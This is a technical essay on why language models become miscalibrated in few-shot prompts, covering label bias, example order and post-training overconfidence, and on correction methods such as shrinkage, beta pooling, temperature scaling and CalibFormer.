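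Writing an explanation can make a model overconfident because the final answer only has to follow from the text before it. In one example, the question was what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralysed, and the correct option was "analyse". LLaMA-30B wrote that you could go somewhere to see things, then chose "go somewhere" with a probability of 0.972. That probability may be a fair estimate of whether the answer matches the explanation, but not of whether the explanation makes sense. Zhang and colleagues report that calibration got significantly worse when models wrote explanations before answering.

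This could account for much of the overconfidence on Commonsense QA, even if the example's answer doesn't conflict with the model's prior knowledge. An experimenter could check by giving the model the same example with and without its explanation, since any such conflict would be present in both cases.

### A preference for labels in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favours labels that appear often in the prompt (majority-label bias), labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias) and words that were common in its training text (common-token bias). When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time, although half of the test reviews were positive. On DBpedia, which has equal numbers of texts on each topic, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

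Common-token bias is present without any examples, so it can't easily explain a jump when the first example is added. Majority-label bias fits the timing better, because a prompt with one example always contains only one label. If the labels are drawn at random from two equally common ones, the average difference between their shares of the examples is 100 percentage points with one example, 50 with two, 38 with four and 27 with eight.

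Zhao and colleagues attribute a drop in accuracy when going from no examples to one to this bias, since the model often just repeated the one label it had seen. They list SST-2 as one of four datasets with a drop, but in their table the small model's accuracy on SST-2 rises from 57.2% to 67.3%, and the fourth dataset with a drop is CB.

| Accuracy of GPT-3 2.7B | 0 examples | 1 example | 0 examples, corrected | 1 example, corrected |
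|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 44.7% | 33.0% | 63.2% | 59.6% |
| TREC (types of question) | 31.0% | 24.3% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| CB | 44.6% | 33.8% | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| DBpedia | 36.0% | 25.9% | 38.7% | 61.6% |

The first example raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter model on all six classification tasks, and that of LLaMA-30B in the calibration measurements. But a label bias too weak to lower accuracy can still make calibration worse. Suppose a model labels half of a set of reviews positive and half negative, always with a confidence of 0.80, and is right 80% of the time for each label. Adding a positive example to the prompt then multiplies the odds of "positive" by three. For the reviews labeled positive, the odds of "positive" rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a confidence of 0.92, so the model is overconfident by 0.12. For the reviews labeled negative, the odds of "negative" fall from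 4:1 to 4:3, a confidence of 0.57, so it is underconfident by 0.23. The labels and accuracy stay the same, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.18. On average the model is underconfident, as LLaMA-30B was on SST-2.

Some of this tilt may be reasonable. A Bayesian who has no idea how common positive reviews are, and then sees a single positive example, should think the next review is twice as likely to be positive as negative. But researchers often balance their test sets, and the model doesn't have that information.

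One could test for label bias by comparing questions whose correct label matches the example's with questions whose correct label differs. If the model is biased toward the example's label, it should be overconfident when it picks that label and underconfident when it picks another. There is no reason to expect this pattern if the problem is instead a conflict over what the task is.

### The correction with a contentless input

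Zhao and colleagues estimate the bias of a prompt by asking the model to label an input that has no content. With their two film-review examples followed by "N/A", GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 0.618 when it should have been 0.5. They average over three such inputs: "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string. Then they divide each label's probability $\hat p$ by the probability $\hat p_{\text{cf}}$ that it received for the contentless input,

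$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\hat p(y)}{\hat p_{\text{cf}}(y)},$$

and choose the label with the highest score. Suppose that a real review gets 0.58 for "positive" and 0.42 for "negative". The scores are $0.58/0.618 = 0.94$ and $0.42/0.382 = 1.10$, so the answer changes to "negative". With two labels, this amounts to requiring a probability above 0.618, instead of 0.5, before answering "positive".

The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With it, adding the first example raised the small model's accuracy on DBpedia instead of lowering it. The first example still lowered accuracy on AGNews and TREC, but by less than without the correction, and it lowered accuracy on CB by more.

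The corrected probabilities can still be badly calibrated, because the method never compares the model's confidence with how often its answers are right. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 when it should be 0.80, the corrected probability is still 0.98 after the scores are rescaled to sum to one.

Dhar and colleagues tested a related correction on Phi-4-mini. It estimates the bias by removing each example from the prompt in turn and having the model predict its label. With the correction, average ECE rose from 0.257 to 0.278, and ECE fell on only two of the eight tasks. This is some evidence that label bias wasn't the main cause of that model's poor calibration, although a bad estimate of the bias could also explain the result.

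### Random and reversed labels

Assigning labels at random can help show why the first example matters. If it matters because it shows the format or contains a particular label, it should have much the same effect when its label is wrong. If the problem is a conflict with what the model knows about the task, wrong labels should make the problem worse.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) measured how accuracy changed when the examples had random labels. When each label was equally likely to be drawn, regardless of its frequency in the real data, random labels lowered accuracy by 1.9 and 5.0 percentage points for two of the models. When labels were drawn at their real frequencies, the losses shrank to 1.3 and 3.5 points. So nearly a third of the already small loss came from showing labels in the wrong proportions. Accuracy fell more on a few datasets, including financial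 news and some hate-speech collections.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with Llama and Falcon models and measured probabilities as well as accuracy. They used every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the prompt. With random labels, the models eventually became less certain and gave the right label less probability, even where accuracy barely changed. For Llama 2 70B on SST-2, in the longest prompts, the average log-probability of the right label was 0.51 lower with random labels than with true ones, which means its typical probability was 60% as high. Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues missed much of this because they measured only accuracy, used 16 examples and mostly tested smaller models.

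In some small Falcon models, predictions at first improved even though the labels were random. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the models recognising the task.

Kossen and colleagues also reversed the labels, so that "positive" meant a bad review. This put the examples in conflict with the models' prior knowledge and made the models less certain. In the longest prompts, the entropy of Llama 2 70B's predictions was 0.17 higher with reversed labels than with ordinary ones on SST-2, and 1.00 higher on AGNews. A conflict would also increase uncertainty under a robust mixture prior, but would leave it unchanged under a simple normal prior. If models generally react this way, a conflict is more likely to explain underconfidence than the overconfidence on the reasoning tasks. However, Kossen and colleagues didn't measure ECE, and a less certain model can still be overconfident if its accuracy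 has fallen further than its confidence.

### Copies of the same example

Zhang and colleagues also gave LLaMA-7B the same film review several times, either with its label each time or with the label only once, at the end. With a single example, accuracy was 0.740 and the ECE was 0.098.

| LLaMA-7B on SST-2 | Accuracy, 2 examples | ECE, 2 examples | Accuracy, 8 examples | ECE, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
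| Different examples | 0.877 | 0.132 | 0.954 | 0.064 |
| Same example repeated | 0.693 | 0.155 | 0.820 | 0.111 |
| Same review repeated, one label | 0.668 | 0.208 | 0.607 | 0.219 |

A learner that recognises a copy should ignore it. Once the original is in the prompt, an exact copy is certain whichever task is the true one, so

$$\frac{P(\text{copy} \mid \text{original}, \text{task A})}{P(\text{copy} \mid \text{original}, \text{task B})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1,$$

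and the odds between the tasks don't change. Accuracy and ECE should both have stayed at their one-example values. (If the user had drawn two examples independently and happened to get the same one twice, the second would count as evidence. With film reviews, that is unlikely.)

LLaMA-7B did react to the copies, but not as simple overcounting would predict. In the earlier coin model, the learner should assign a probability of 0.67 after one toss, but it assigns 0.75 if it counts the toss twice and 0.90 if it counts it eight times. Its confidence rises while its accuracy stays the same, so its ECE rises from 0.08 to 0.23. LLaMA-7B's ECE instead fell from 0.155 with two copies to 0.111 with eight, while its accuracy rose. Perhaps the extra copies reinforced the answer format.

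Label bias alone could also account for some of the damage in this comparison, because a prompt made of copies contains only one label, while two different examples have different labels about half of the time. A fairer test would compare two copies of one review with two different reviews that have the same label. The gap in ECE between 0.132 and 0.155 is also small compared with the standard deviation of 0.058 across repetitions for LLaMA-30B with two examples on this task.

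### The order of the examples

The order of the examples can greatly affect some language models' predictions, although it would make no difference to a Bayesian who treats the examples as exchangeable. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of two film reviews, GPT-3 2.7B's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 51.3%. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and reversed labels and found that the predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last.

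Dhar and colleagues measured how example order affects calibration by averaging Phi-4-mini's probabilities over five orderings of the same examples. This lowered the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.214 with random examples and from 0.183 to 0.141 with similar ones, so most of the error remained. Some of the improvement may not come from removing order effects. If the orderings favour different labels, averaging lowers the model's confidence, which helps any overconfident model.

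Example order can't explain the jump at the first example, because a single example has only one order, but it could affect how quickly calibration recovers afterwards. If the model keeps giving the last label too much weight, adding more examples won't fully correct the imbalance.

### Overconfidence from post-training

Post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, tends to make it overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, and for the tuned ones it was 0.19 with the same plain prompt and 0.22 with their usual chat format.

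They also found an "ownership bias". When a tuned model judged whether an answer was true, it gave the answer a probability about 16 percentage points higher, on average, if the answer appeared as its own reply rather than in the user's message. The difference was 27 points when the model described its confidence in words such as "high", which the researchers converted to numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same bias. None of these prompts contained solved examples, so conflicting examples can't have caused the overconfidence.

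He et al. compared released models and found that the tuned ones were overconfident, and that giving them five examples instead of none made little difference to their calibration. To look for the cause, they fine-tuned Llama 7B on a toy task, picking a given word from four options. When they trained only the format of the reply, the model's calibration on MMLU stayed close to that of the base model with five examples. When they trained the choice of answer, the model became overconfident on MMLU, although the toy task was unrelated to exam questions.

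In measurements by Zhang and colleagues, tuned models had no jump at the first example on SST-2, as one might expect from models that already know the format and are already overconfident. The results for AGNews were different.

| ECE on AGNews | 0 examples | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 0.102 | 0.037 | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.193 | 0.059 | 0.044 | 0.077 | 0.043 |
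| Llama 2 Chat 7B (tuned) | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.127 |
| Vicuna 7B (tuned) | 0.063 | 0.139 | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.109 |
| Alpaca 7B (tuned) | 0.043 | 0.123 | 0.190 | 0.112 | 0.065 |

Here the first example helped both base models but made Vicuna and Alpaca worse. Post-training changes the pattern seen with few examples, but not in a consistent direction.

Alpaca is one of the clearest cases in the literature of error rising and then falling again as examples are added. Its accuracy did the opposite, falling from 81% with no examples to 71% with two, then rising to 83% with eight. Accuracy also varied more between repetitions with two examples than with eight, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points compared with 3, so the result with two depended heavily on which examples were in the prompt. A prompt with two examples leaves out at least two of the four news topics, which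 makes label bias a plausible cause. The examples probably didn't contradict what Alpaca had already learned, because they were correctly labelled and it sorted news well without them.

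## Correcting low-shot confidence by pooling and recalibration

A user can correct a model's confidence without knowing what made it wrong. If confidence averages 0.95 and accuracy is 0.70, the correction is the same whether the cause was overcounting, label bias or a prior-data conflict. But accuracy is hard to estimate from four labelled examples alone, because a model that is right 80% of the time will get two or fewer of the four right about 18% of the time. Statisticians improve such estimates by shrinkage, which pulls each one towards a more stable value, such as the average over similar tasks.

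### Why shrinkage lowers the total error

Suppose there are $k$ tasks with true values $\theta_i$, and we have one estimate $X_i$ of each, with normal noise of variance 1. In 1961, James and Stein proposed replacing each estimate with

$$\hat\theta_i = \mu + \left(1-\frac{k-2}{S}\right)(X_i-\mu), \qquad S=\sum_j (X_j-\mu)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is any guess made in advance. The noise spreads the estimates out more than the true values, since $S$ averages $k+\sum_j(\theta_j-\mu)^2$. If $S$ is close to $k$, nearly all the spread is probably noise, and the formula pulls the estimates most of the way to $\mu$. If $S$ is much larger, the tasks really do differ, and the estimates hardly move.

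To see why this needs at least three tasks, write $c$ in place of $k-2$. For normal noise, the average of $(X_i-\theta_i)\,g(X)$ equals the average of $\partial g/\partial X_i$. Applying this identity to the squared error and adding up over the tasks gives

$$\text{expected total squared error} = k - \bigl[2c(k-2)-c^2\bigr]\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac1S\right].$$

The bracket is largest at $c=k-2$, where it equals $(k-2)^2$. With three or more tasks, the total error is therefore below $k$, the error of the unadjusted estimates, whatever the true values are. With two tasks, the best $c$ is zero, so the adjustment can't reduce the error. If all the true values equal $\mu$, the total error is 2 instead of $k$.

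The formula is also an approximate Bayesian calculation. If the true values come from a normal prior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, the correct weight on $\mu$ is $1/(1+\tau^2)$. The term $(k-2)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of that weight, so the formula uses data from the tasks to estimate how strong the prior should be.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried this on 18 baseball players. They used each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his batting average for the rest of it. They shrank each player's average towards the average of all 18, which changes $k-2$ to $k-3$ because the group average is also estimated. The formula gave the group average a weight of 0.79 and the player's own record 0.21, so the group average counted for about as much as 170 at-bats. Shrinking reduced the total squared error from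 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

### Pooling the results of four examples

A language model's accuracy on a new task has to be estimated from a few right or wrong answers. The normal formula fits such data poorly, but a beta prior serves the same purpose. Suppose that the model's accuracy on past tasks averaged 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A beta prior with mean $m$ and variance $v$ has the weight of $m(1-m)/v-1$ observations, or about ten here. The prior is therefore Beta(8, 2), as if the model had already answered eight questions right and two wrong.

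The user has four solved examples. Removing each from the prompt in turn and asking the model to predict its label from the other three gives four test results without any new labels. If two of the four predictions are right, the pooled estimate of the accuracy is

$$\frac{8+2}{10+4} = \frac{10}{14} = 0.71.$$

This holds whether the model states a confidence of 0.60 or 0.99, because the calculation never uses the stated confidence.

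The table gives the root-mean-square error of each estimate over tasks whose accuracies follow the prior. Ignoring the examples and using the average accuracy on past tasks would give an error of 0.12.

| Examples tested | Error using the examples alone | Error of the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

With fewer than ten examples, the average accuracy on past tasks is a better guide to a new task's accuracy than the new task's own results, and combining the two is better still. But the combined estimate remains rough. After two right answers in four, the uncertainty about the task's accuracy, measured as a standard deviation, falls only from 0.121 to 0.117.

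This test doesn't work with a single example in the prompt, because removing that example leaves a zero-shot prompt. LLaMA-30B was right on 60.7% of the SST-2 film reviews with no examples and 93.0% with one, so its zero-shot result would have been a poor estimate of its one-shot accuracy.

The same prior can be used to check whether the new data conflict with it, as Evans and Moshonov proposed. The next table shows the probability of each result or a worse one under Beta(8, 2). The last column uses a robust mixture prior, which assumes a 10% chance that the past tasks are irrelevant, in which case every accuracy is equally likely.

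| Right out of four | Chance of that many or fewer | Pooled estimate | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With four examples, only near-total failure would be clearly unusual for a model that is usually right 80% of the time. Getting two wrong is unremarkable, and getting only one right is borderline, at 0.052. If the model's true accuracy on the new task were only 0.50, it would get all four wrong 6% of the time. With eight examples, three or fewer right would fall below the 5% threshold, and a model with an accuracy of 0.50 would do that badly 36% of the time.

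### The unusual task

Pooling lowers the average error over many tasks, but it can make the estimate for a single task much worse. If the model's true accuracy on the new task is 0.30, the pooled estimate after four examples will average 0.66. Its typical error is 0.36, compared with 0.23 for an estimate from the examples alone. Under Beta(8, 2), pooling gives a smaller expected squared error when the true accuracy is between 0.47 and 0.95, which covers about 91% of tasks. The other 9% include the tasks on which the model fails badly, which a user most needs to know about.

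In the baseball data, Roberto Clemente hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats and .346 afterwards. The James–Stein formula predicted .290, which was slightly less accurate than using his early average. For a single player, the formula's expected squared error can be up to about $k/4$ times that of the player's own record, where $k$ is the number of players.

Efron and Morris address this with "limited translation" estimators, which follow the James–Stein estimate but stay within a set distance of the data. For the 18 players, a limit of 0.68 standard deviations cut the largest possible expected squared error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for the unadjusted record. It kept 80% of the James–Stein estimate's reduction in total error. The prediction for Clemente rose to .351, very close to the actual figure.

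In 1971, Efron and Morris had suggested similar compromises for a single unknown with a normal prior. In the earlier example, where the prior is $N(0,1)$ and the observation is 6, a limit of one standard deviation moves the estimate from 3 to 5. If the observation is 1, the posterior mean of 0.5 is within the limit, so the estimate doesn't change. As with a robust mixture, the prior keeps its usual influence unless it conflicts with the data, in which case it loses most of that influence.

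A limit also preserves estimates that are extreme only by chance. Thurman Munson hit .178 in his first 45 at-bats and .316 over the rest of the season. James–Stein predicted .244 and the limited version .218, so the limit made the worst prediction in the set worse. The early at-bats didn't show that Clemente was exceptional and Munson unlucky, but Clemente's record in earlier years showed that he was exceptional. If a user likewise knows beforehand that a task is unlike the past ones, it shouldn't be pooled with them at all.

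### Temperature scaling and binning

A pooled accuracy gives every answer on a task the same confidence. That may be well calibrated, but it doesn't help decide which answers to check. Recalibration methods instead adjust the model's own confidences.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks, divides the scores behind the label probabilities by a constant $T$, which never changes the chosen label. With two labels, this divides the log-odds by $T$, so every confidence moves towards 0.5 if $T$ is above 1 and away from 0.5 if $T$ is below 1. At $T=2$, for example, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

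Scaling-binning, a method from Kumar, Liang and Ma, fits a scaling function, sorts the scaled confidences into bins with equal numbers of answers, and replaces each confidence with the average for its bin. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on LLaMA-2-7B, with ten bins. The table shows the results with one example in the prompt. In the "fixed prompt" column, they fitted a temperature for one particular prompt instead of sharing one temperature among many prompts.

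| ECE with one example | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling, fixed prompt | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.223 | 0.197 | 0.176 | 0.007 |
| CB (true, false or neither) | 0.316 | 0.357 | 0.217 | 0.109 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.009 |

Temperature scaling barely helped on SST-2, and the shared temperature made the ECE worse on the other three datasets. This may be because different prompts need different corrections, which would explain why the fixed prompt usually did better. Another possible reason is that a model can be overconfident in some answers and underconfident in others with the same prompt, and a single temperature can't correct both. In the earlier label-bias example, the model was overconfident when it chose the label in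 the prompt and underconfident when it chose the other.

Scaling-binning worked far better on ECE. The paper reports that it brings ECE below 0.1, but several of the reported values for CB and RTE are higher.

Both methods learn their corrections from a labelled training set, which a low-shot user doesn't have. Ten bins with 20 labelled answers each would take 200 labels, and the accuracy in each bin would still be uncertain by about 9 percentage points. Someone with 200 labelled examples could also put many more in the prompt.

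Binning can also achieve calibration by throwing information away. Suppose that half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 95% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.70 and are right 55% of the time. The ECE is 0.095 and the Brier score is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(0.04^2+0.95\times0.05\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(0.15^2+0.55\times0.45\bigr)=0.160.$$

If a single bin covers all the answers, each gets a confidence of 0.75, the overall accuracy. The ECE drops to zero, but the Brier score rises to $0.75\times0.25=0.188$, and the user can no longer tell which answers are safe to trust. Using more bins preserves more of the difference between answers, unless most of the confidences are so close together that the bins separate answers of similar accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compare the methods only by ECE, so we can't tell from the figure of 0.007 how useful the corrected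 confidences were.

### The prompt's own examples as a validation set

Dhar and colleagues designed a correction that needs no labels beyond those in the prompt. A language model processes a prompt from left to right, so it predicts each example's label before reaching it. Comparing these predictions with the true labels shows how reliable the model's confidence is on this task with this prompt. A small neural network called CalibFormer uses this comparison to correct the model's confidence.

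At each example, and again at the unsolved question, the network takes in five numbers:

- the probability of the model's preferred label
- the probability of its second choice
- whether its prediction for the previous example was right
- the probability it gave to the previous example's true label, $g$
- the squared error $(1-g)^2$

None of these depends on the subject of the task or the number of labels. The network outputs the probability that the model's answer is right. A further step finds the temperature that gives the preferred label this probability, which also adjusts the probabilities of the other labels.

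The network has about 610,000 parameters, far fewer than the language models it corrects. The researchers trained it once, on predictions by three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b) for ten classification tasks. These models were all overconfident in similar ways, so the researchers also flattened some of the probabilities and replaced some of the true labels to simulate models that were nearly calibrated or badly wrong.

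They then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. For comparison, they fitted a temperature to each prompt from the same left-to-right predictions. The Brier scores here sum the squared errors over all labels, so they range from 0 to 2.

| Average over tasks, random examples | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature | ECE, CalibFormer | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, temperature | Brier, CalibFormer |
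|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 | 0.646 | 0.575 | 0.560 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0.406 | 0.372 | 0.356 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.298 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (four tasks) | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.223 |

CalibFormer had the lowest average ECE and Brier score for every model. The Brier score improved much less than the ECE because recalibration cannot make the answers more accurate. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemini, temperature scaling lowered the ECE but worsened the Brier score, so a user who looked only at ECE would have thought that the confidences had improved.

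Two methods from the previous section worked much less well for Phi-4-mini. Averaging over several orderings of the examples left most of the error, and correcting for label bias increased it and lowered average accuracy from 59.0% to 56.2%.

Temperature scaling could succeed here, despite the LLaMA-2-7B results, because Phi-4-mini was overconfident on most tasks, so a correction in one direction could remove much of the error, and because each prompt had its own temperature. When the initial error was small, the noise in a temperature fitted to so few examples made calibration worse. On Amazon reviews, temperature scaling raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 0.049 to 0.070, while CalibFormer raised it only to 0.054. The highest ECE remaining after CalibFormer was 0.131, for Phi-4-mini on When2Call, the test of when to use an external tool.

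One can interpret CalibFormer as learned pooling, although Dhar and colleagues don't describe it that way. The training tasks take the place of Beta(8, 2) by showing how often answers with a given confidence tend to be right, and the prompt's examples then move that estimate up or down. Some of the paper's other results support this reading. Across the three smaller models, with 5 to 15 examples, CalibFormer's average ECE was 0.054, compared with 0.055 for a version that used only confidence and correctness. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 0.057 using the two probabilities for the unsolved question and the averages of the five numbers over the examples. Most of the benefit thus seems to come from information that a pooling formula would also use, and little from the order of the examples.

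It isn't clear how well the network works in the range where calibration error jumped. During training, its loss counted only from the sixth position onward, when the language model had already seen five solved examples, so the network wasn't trained to give a confidence after one or two. The researchers excluded the earlier positions to make the network rely on the record in the prompt instead of memorising the usual accuracy on its training tasks. In tests with 3 to 10 examples, it cut the average ECE from 0.190 to 0.060, but that average combines prompts with three or four examples with longer ones.

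The improvement will probably be smaller with only one or two examples. A one-example prompt provides a single past prediction, which the model made without seeing any examples. In the Beta(8, 2) calculation, one right answer would raise the estimate from 0.80 to 0.82, and one wrong answer would lower it to 0.73. Any method would therefore have to rely mostly on what it had learned from other tasks.

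### Surprise as a correction signal

The method closest to detecting a conflict is one by Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*. They define the surprise of an example as

$$-\log p(\text{true label} \mid \text{input, earlier examples}),$$

which is 0.1 if the model gave the true label a probability of 0.9 and 3.0 if it gave it 0.05. This is closely related to $g$, the fourth number that CalibFormer uses, since surprise is $-\log g$.

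The motivation is Bayesian. Let $z$ be the hidden task, and let $e$ and $y$ be the new example's input and label. With averages taken over the belief held before the example, the new probability of a label $y'$ is

$$\mathbb E[p(y'\mid z)] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(p(y'\mid z),\,p(e,y\mid z)\bigr)}{\mathbb E[p(e,y\mid z)]}.$$

The denominator tends to be small when the example is surprising, which makes the shift larger. For Beta(8, 2), the shift is exactly inversely proportional to the answer's probability. A wrong answer is a quarter as probable as a right one and moves the estimate four times as far, by 0.073 instead of 0.018. Tan and colleagues note that this link isn't guaranteed, because the denominator also depends on how probable the input is.

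To test the idea, they added different examples to a fixed prompt on four two-label tasks and measured how each model's overall preference for one label changed. More surprising examples went with larger shifts towards their own label. The models also tended to move away from labels they had seen recently, the opposite of GPT-3's recency bias.

The method feeds the surprises into a small recurrent network, which processes them in order and calculates how much to raise or lower each label's probability for the unsolved question. With three examples in the prompt, the method raised average accuracy from 74.1% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

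This method is quite different from a conflict check, which tests whether the labels are more surprising than they should be if the prior is right. Some surprise is expected, because even a calibrated model is wrong one time in ten when its confidence is 0.9. A conflict is also a reason to be less sure, whereas this method shifts probability between labels and may raise or lower confidence. The researchers measured accuracy and didn't report ECE. They also found that the size of the surprise mattered little. When they kept only its sign, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on SST-2, MRPC and QNLI and rose slightly on MNLI.

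The network also needs labelled training data for each combination of model and task. The experiments used up to 15,000 examples per dataset. Dhar and colleagues left the network out of their comparison because it requires a fixed number of labels.

### New subjects and questions without labels

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* shows that questions from a new subject can help correct a model's confidence even when the user doesn't have the answers. A model that is overconfident about virology will probably be overconfident on new virology questions, so recognising the subject gives some idea of the right correction.

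The researchers built training sets from labelled exam questions in 57 subjects, in mixtures such as 80% abstract algebra and 20% virology. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to take 20 unlabelled questions from a mixture and predict a precision curve, which gives the share of answers above each confidence threshold that are correct. This curve can be used to correct the confidences. For example, if 90 of the 100 answers above 0.8 are correct, and 57 of the 60 above 0.9 are correct, then 33 of the 40 answers in between are correct, so their confidence should be about 0.83.

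| ECE | PaLM2-Large, exam questions | LLaMA-65B, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| One average curve for all subjects | 0.082 | 0.103 |
| Temperature fitted to 20 labelled questions | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Curve predicted from 20 unlabelled questions | 0.053 | 0.074 |

The average curve made PaLM2-Large's calibration worse, which shows that pooling can do harm when it ignores differences between tasks. The temperature fitted to 20 labelled questions from the right mixture also did harm, probably because 20 answers are too few for a reliable fit. The predicted curve helped both models modestly.

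The researchers also used the curves to choose a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of PaLM2-Large's answers should be right. Thresholds chosen from the predicted curve met this target in 85% of mixtures, compared with 47% for thresholds chosen directly from the 20 labelled answers. With only five unlabelled questions, the success rate was still 81%.

Most of these tests used new mixtures of familiar subjects. In a separate test on text-inference questions from ten held-out domains, thresholds from the predicted curve met the 90% target 74% of the time, compared with 43% for thresholds from the labelled answers. The recalibrator still needs training on labelled questions from other domains, and the researchers trained a separate one for each language model.

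*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels, even in training. The method prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true, compares the probability of "True" with the probabilities for alternative answers, and adjusts some of the model's weights to bring its stated confidence closer to the result. The comparison matters because models tend to affirm whatever answer they are shown. To save computation, the method starts updating the weights only when a change in the model's uncertainty suggests that it is receiving a new kind of question.

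This lowered the ECE by 56% to 78% across four small models, tested on a stream of 2,000 questions from four datasets. For Llama 3.2-3B, the ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.050. However, the researchers chose the method's settings by comparing ECE in experiments, which requires labels. The method also needs access to the model's weights. It corrects the confidence a model states, so the result may not apply to label probabilities in a few-shot prompt.

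### Deciding whether to trust a low-shot confidence

The following procedure combines these results for a user with a few labelled examples. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Rescale the label probabilities so that they sum to one. Otherwise, probability on words other than the labels can look like underconfidence.

2. Before testing the new task, write down the same model's average accuracy on similar tasks and how much it varied. Convert these into a beta prior, as in the Beta(8, 2) example. If there are no similar tasks, use a uniform prior, which has the weight of two observations. Two right answers in four then give an estimate of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

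3. Predict each example's label from the other examples and count the right answers. If there is only one example, skip this step and the next, and use the prior alone.

4. Work out how likely the prior makes a result this bad. If the chance is below about 0.05, don't rely on the past tasks or on the model's confidence. Label more questions first. A better result doesn't prove that the task is an ordinary one, especially with only four examples.

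5. Compare the model's average confidence on unlabelled questions from the task with the range of accuracies that remain plausible. After two right answers in four, Beta(8, 2) becomes Beta(10, 4), whose central 95% runs from 0.46 to 0.91. An average confidence of 0.80 is compatible with that, but 0.95 is too high.

6. If the average confidence falls outside the range, choose a temperature that brings it to the pooled estimate. On a two-label task where typical confidences are near 0.95, a temperature of about 3.2 brings them to 0.71. It turns 0.99 into 0.81 and 0.80 into 0.61, so the order of the answers survives. With five or more examples and access to label probabilities, a trained calibrator such as CalibFormer is probably the better choice.

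7. See whether the correction changes what you would do. If you would accept an answer at any confidence above 0.60, both 0.95 and 0.71 lead to the same decision. If you need 0.90, they don't, and the remaining uncertainty is too large to settle the matter by calculation. Labelling another 30 randomly chosen questions would roughly halve it, from a standard deviation of 0.12 to about 0.06.
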